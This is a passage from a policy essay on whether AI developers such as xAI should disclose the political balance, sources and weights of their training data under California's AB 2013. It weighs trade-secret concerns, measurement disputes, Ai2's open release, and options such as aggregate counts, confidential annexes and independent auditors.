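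xAI comes close to giving this reason when it warns that developers may drop datasets they fear California will consider too biased. The danger is real, whichever side a company fears. Suppose a corpus has 200 left-leaning documents and 100 right-leaning ones. The developer could bring the ratio down to 1 by deleting 100 of the left-leaning documents. The headline figure would look balanced, but the model would learn from a third less political text and no additional conservative arguments. Publishing the counts as well as the ratio would at least make this visible.

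Staying silent doesn't protect developers from attack, however. Critics have already accused closed models of leaning left and of being trained mostly on right-leaning sources. A company with good figures could answer both accusations. A rule that applied to every large developer would also remove the disadvantage of disclosing first.

More detail can also protect a company. If it published only the names of its sources, one extremist website could cause a scandal. Including each source's share of the data might show that the site supplied only one token in a million. Fear of attack is therefore a stronger reason to avoid a single headline rating than to avoid detailed tables.

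A single rating also faces a technical objection, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure a corpus's leaning. The result can change a great deal with the classifier's error rates or the list of outlets. An official score could make people think the question was settled. Someone who switched chatbots because of a wrong score might be worse off than if they had never seen a score.

But developers regularly publish imperfect measurements. xAI told the court that it tests its models for political bias and publishes information about their performance to help consumers, although researchers also disagree about how to measure bias in answers. The objection doesn't apply to lists of sources, token counts or source weights, because compiling them requires no political judgement. It doesn't apply to releasing the documents either, because people with different definitions could then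 make their own measurements.

### What open-data developers prove

Ai2's release of the Olmo 3 data shows that full disclosure is possible despite the size of a corpus and the record-keeping involved. If a nonprofit can calculate the weight of each group of sources, a much richer company can too.

Commercial laboratories have more to lose, though. Ai2 exists partly to share its methods, so it succeeds when another developer copies its mixture, while a company that sells access to its model may lose customers to that developer. Ai2 also took most of its text from collections that anyone could already download. A commercial laboratory may have licensing contracts that forbid it to release a publisher's archive, and it may have trained on private conversations with users, which it shouldn't publish. A company with billions of dollars in revenue is also a more attractive target for a copyright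 suit.

These differences justify withholding some documents, but they don't explain why a company can't publish the proportions of its data or count its political documents.

### Middle courses

Aggregate figures avoid most of the objections. A developer could publish how many documents support and oppose each policy, divided into broad groups such as news, forums and books. Rivals would learn little about how it assembled its training data, and copyright owners couldn't identify their works. But outsiders couldn't check the counts, so a developer could choose whichever classifier made its data look best.

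Giving vetted auditors access to the training data would make those figures more credible. An auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, draw a random sample on the developer's computers, and have readers from the left and the right label it. The auditor would then publish the totals and error rates but none of the text. Courts do something similar when they let a plaintiff's lawyers examine secret data.

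Other proposals protect secrets in written disclosures. Ball would let developers put sensitive details of their safety plans in a confidential annex, but they would have to justify each redaction publicly and keep an unredacted copy for five years. Anthropic also proposes that companies identify and justify what they leave out. Sokhansanj describes similar provisions in SB 53, California's AI safety law, as a "safety valve". AB 2013 doesn't let a company mark anything as confidential, and adding that option would answer much of xAI's trade-secret claim. A company could abuse the option by redacting every source weight, but the unredacted copy would let a court or regulator check later whether the redactions were justified.

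A requirement to report to a regulator first may also be easier to defend in court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes a law under which drug manufacturers report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit called such arrangements "notably commonplace". But Perault points to another Ninth Circuit case that limited what the government can require even when only officials see the reports.

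The choice of auditor could become a political dispute. People may distrust an auditor the company chose and pays, and the company may distrust one chosen by a political appointee. Two auditors with different politics could read the same sample separately and publish their disagreements. Paying both would cost a large developer very little.

The best answer to the technical objection would be to publish several measures with their errors. A developer could put its document, token, policy and outlet counts in one table, along with the known error rates and the number of outlets on each side. Partisans would still quote whichever figure suited them, but their opponents could find the other figures there, along with the reasons they differ.
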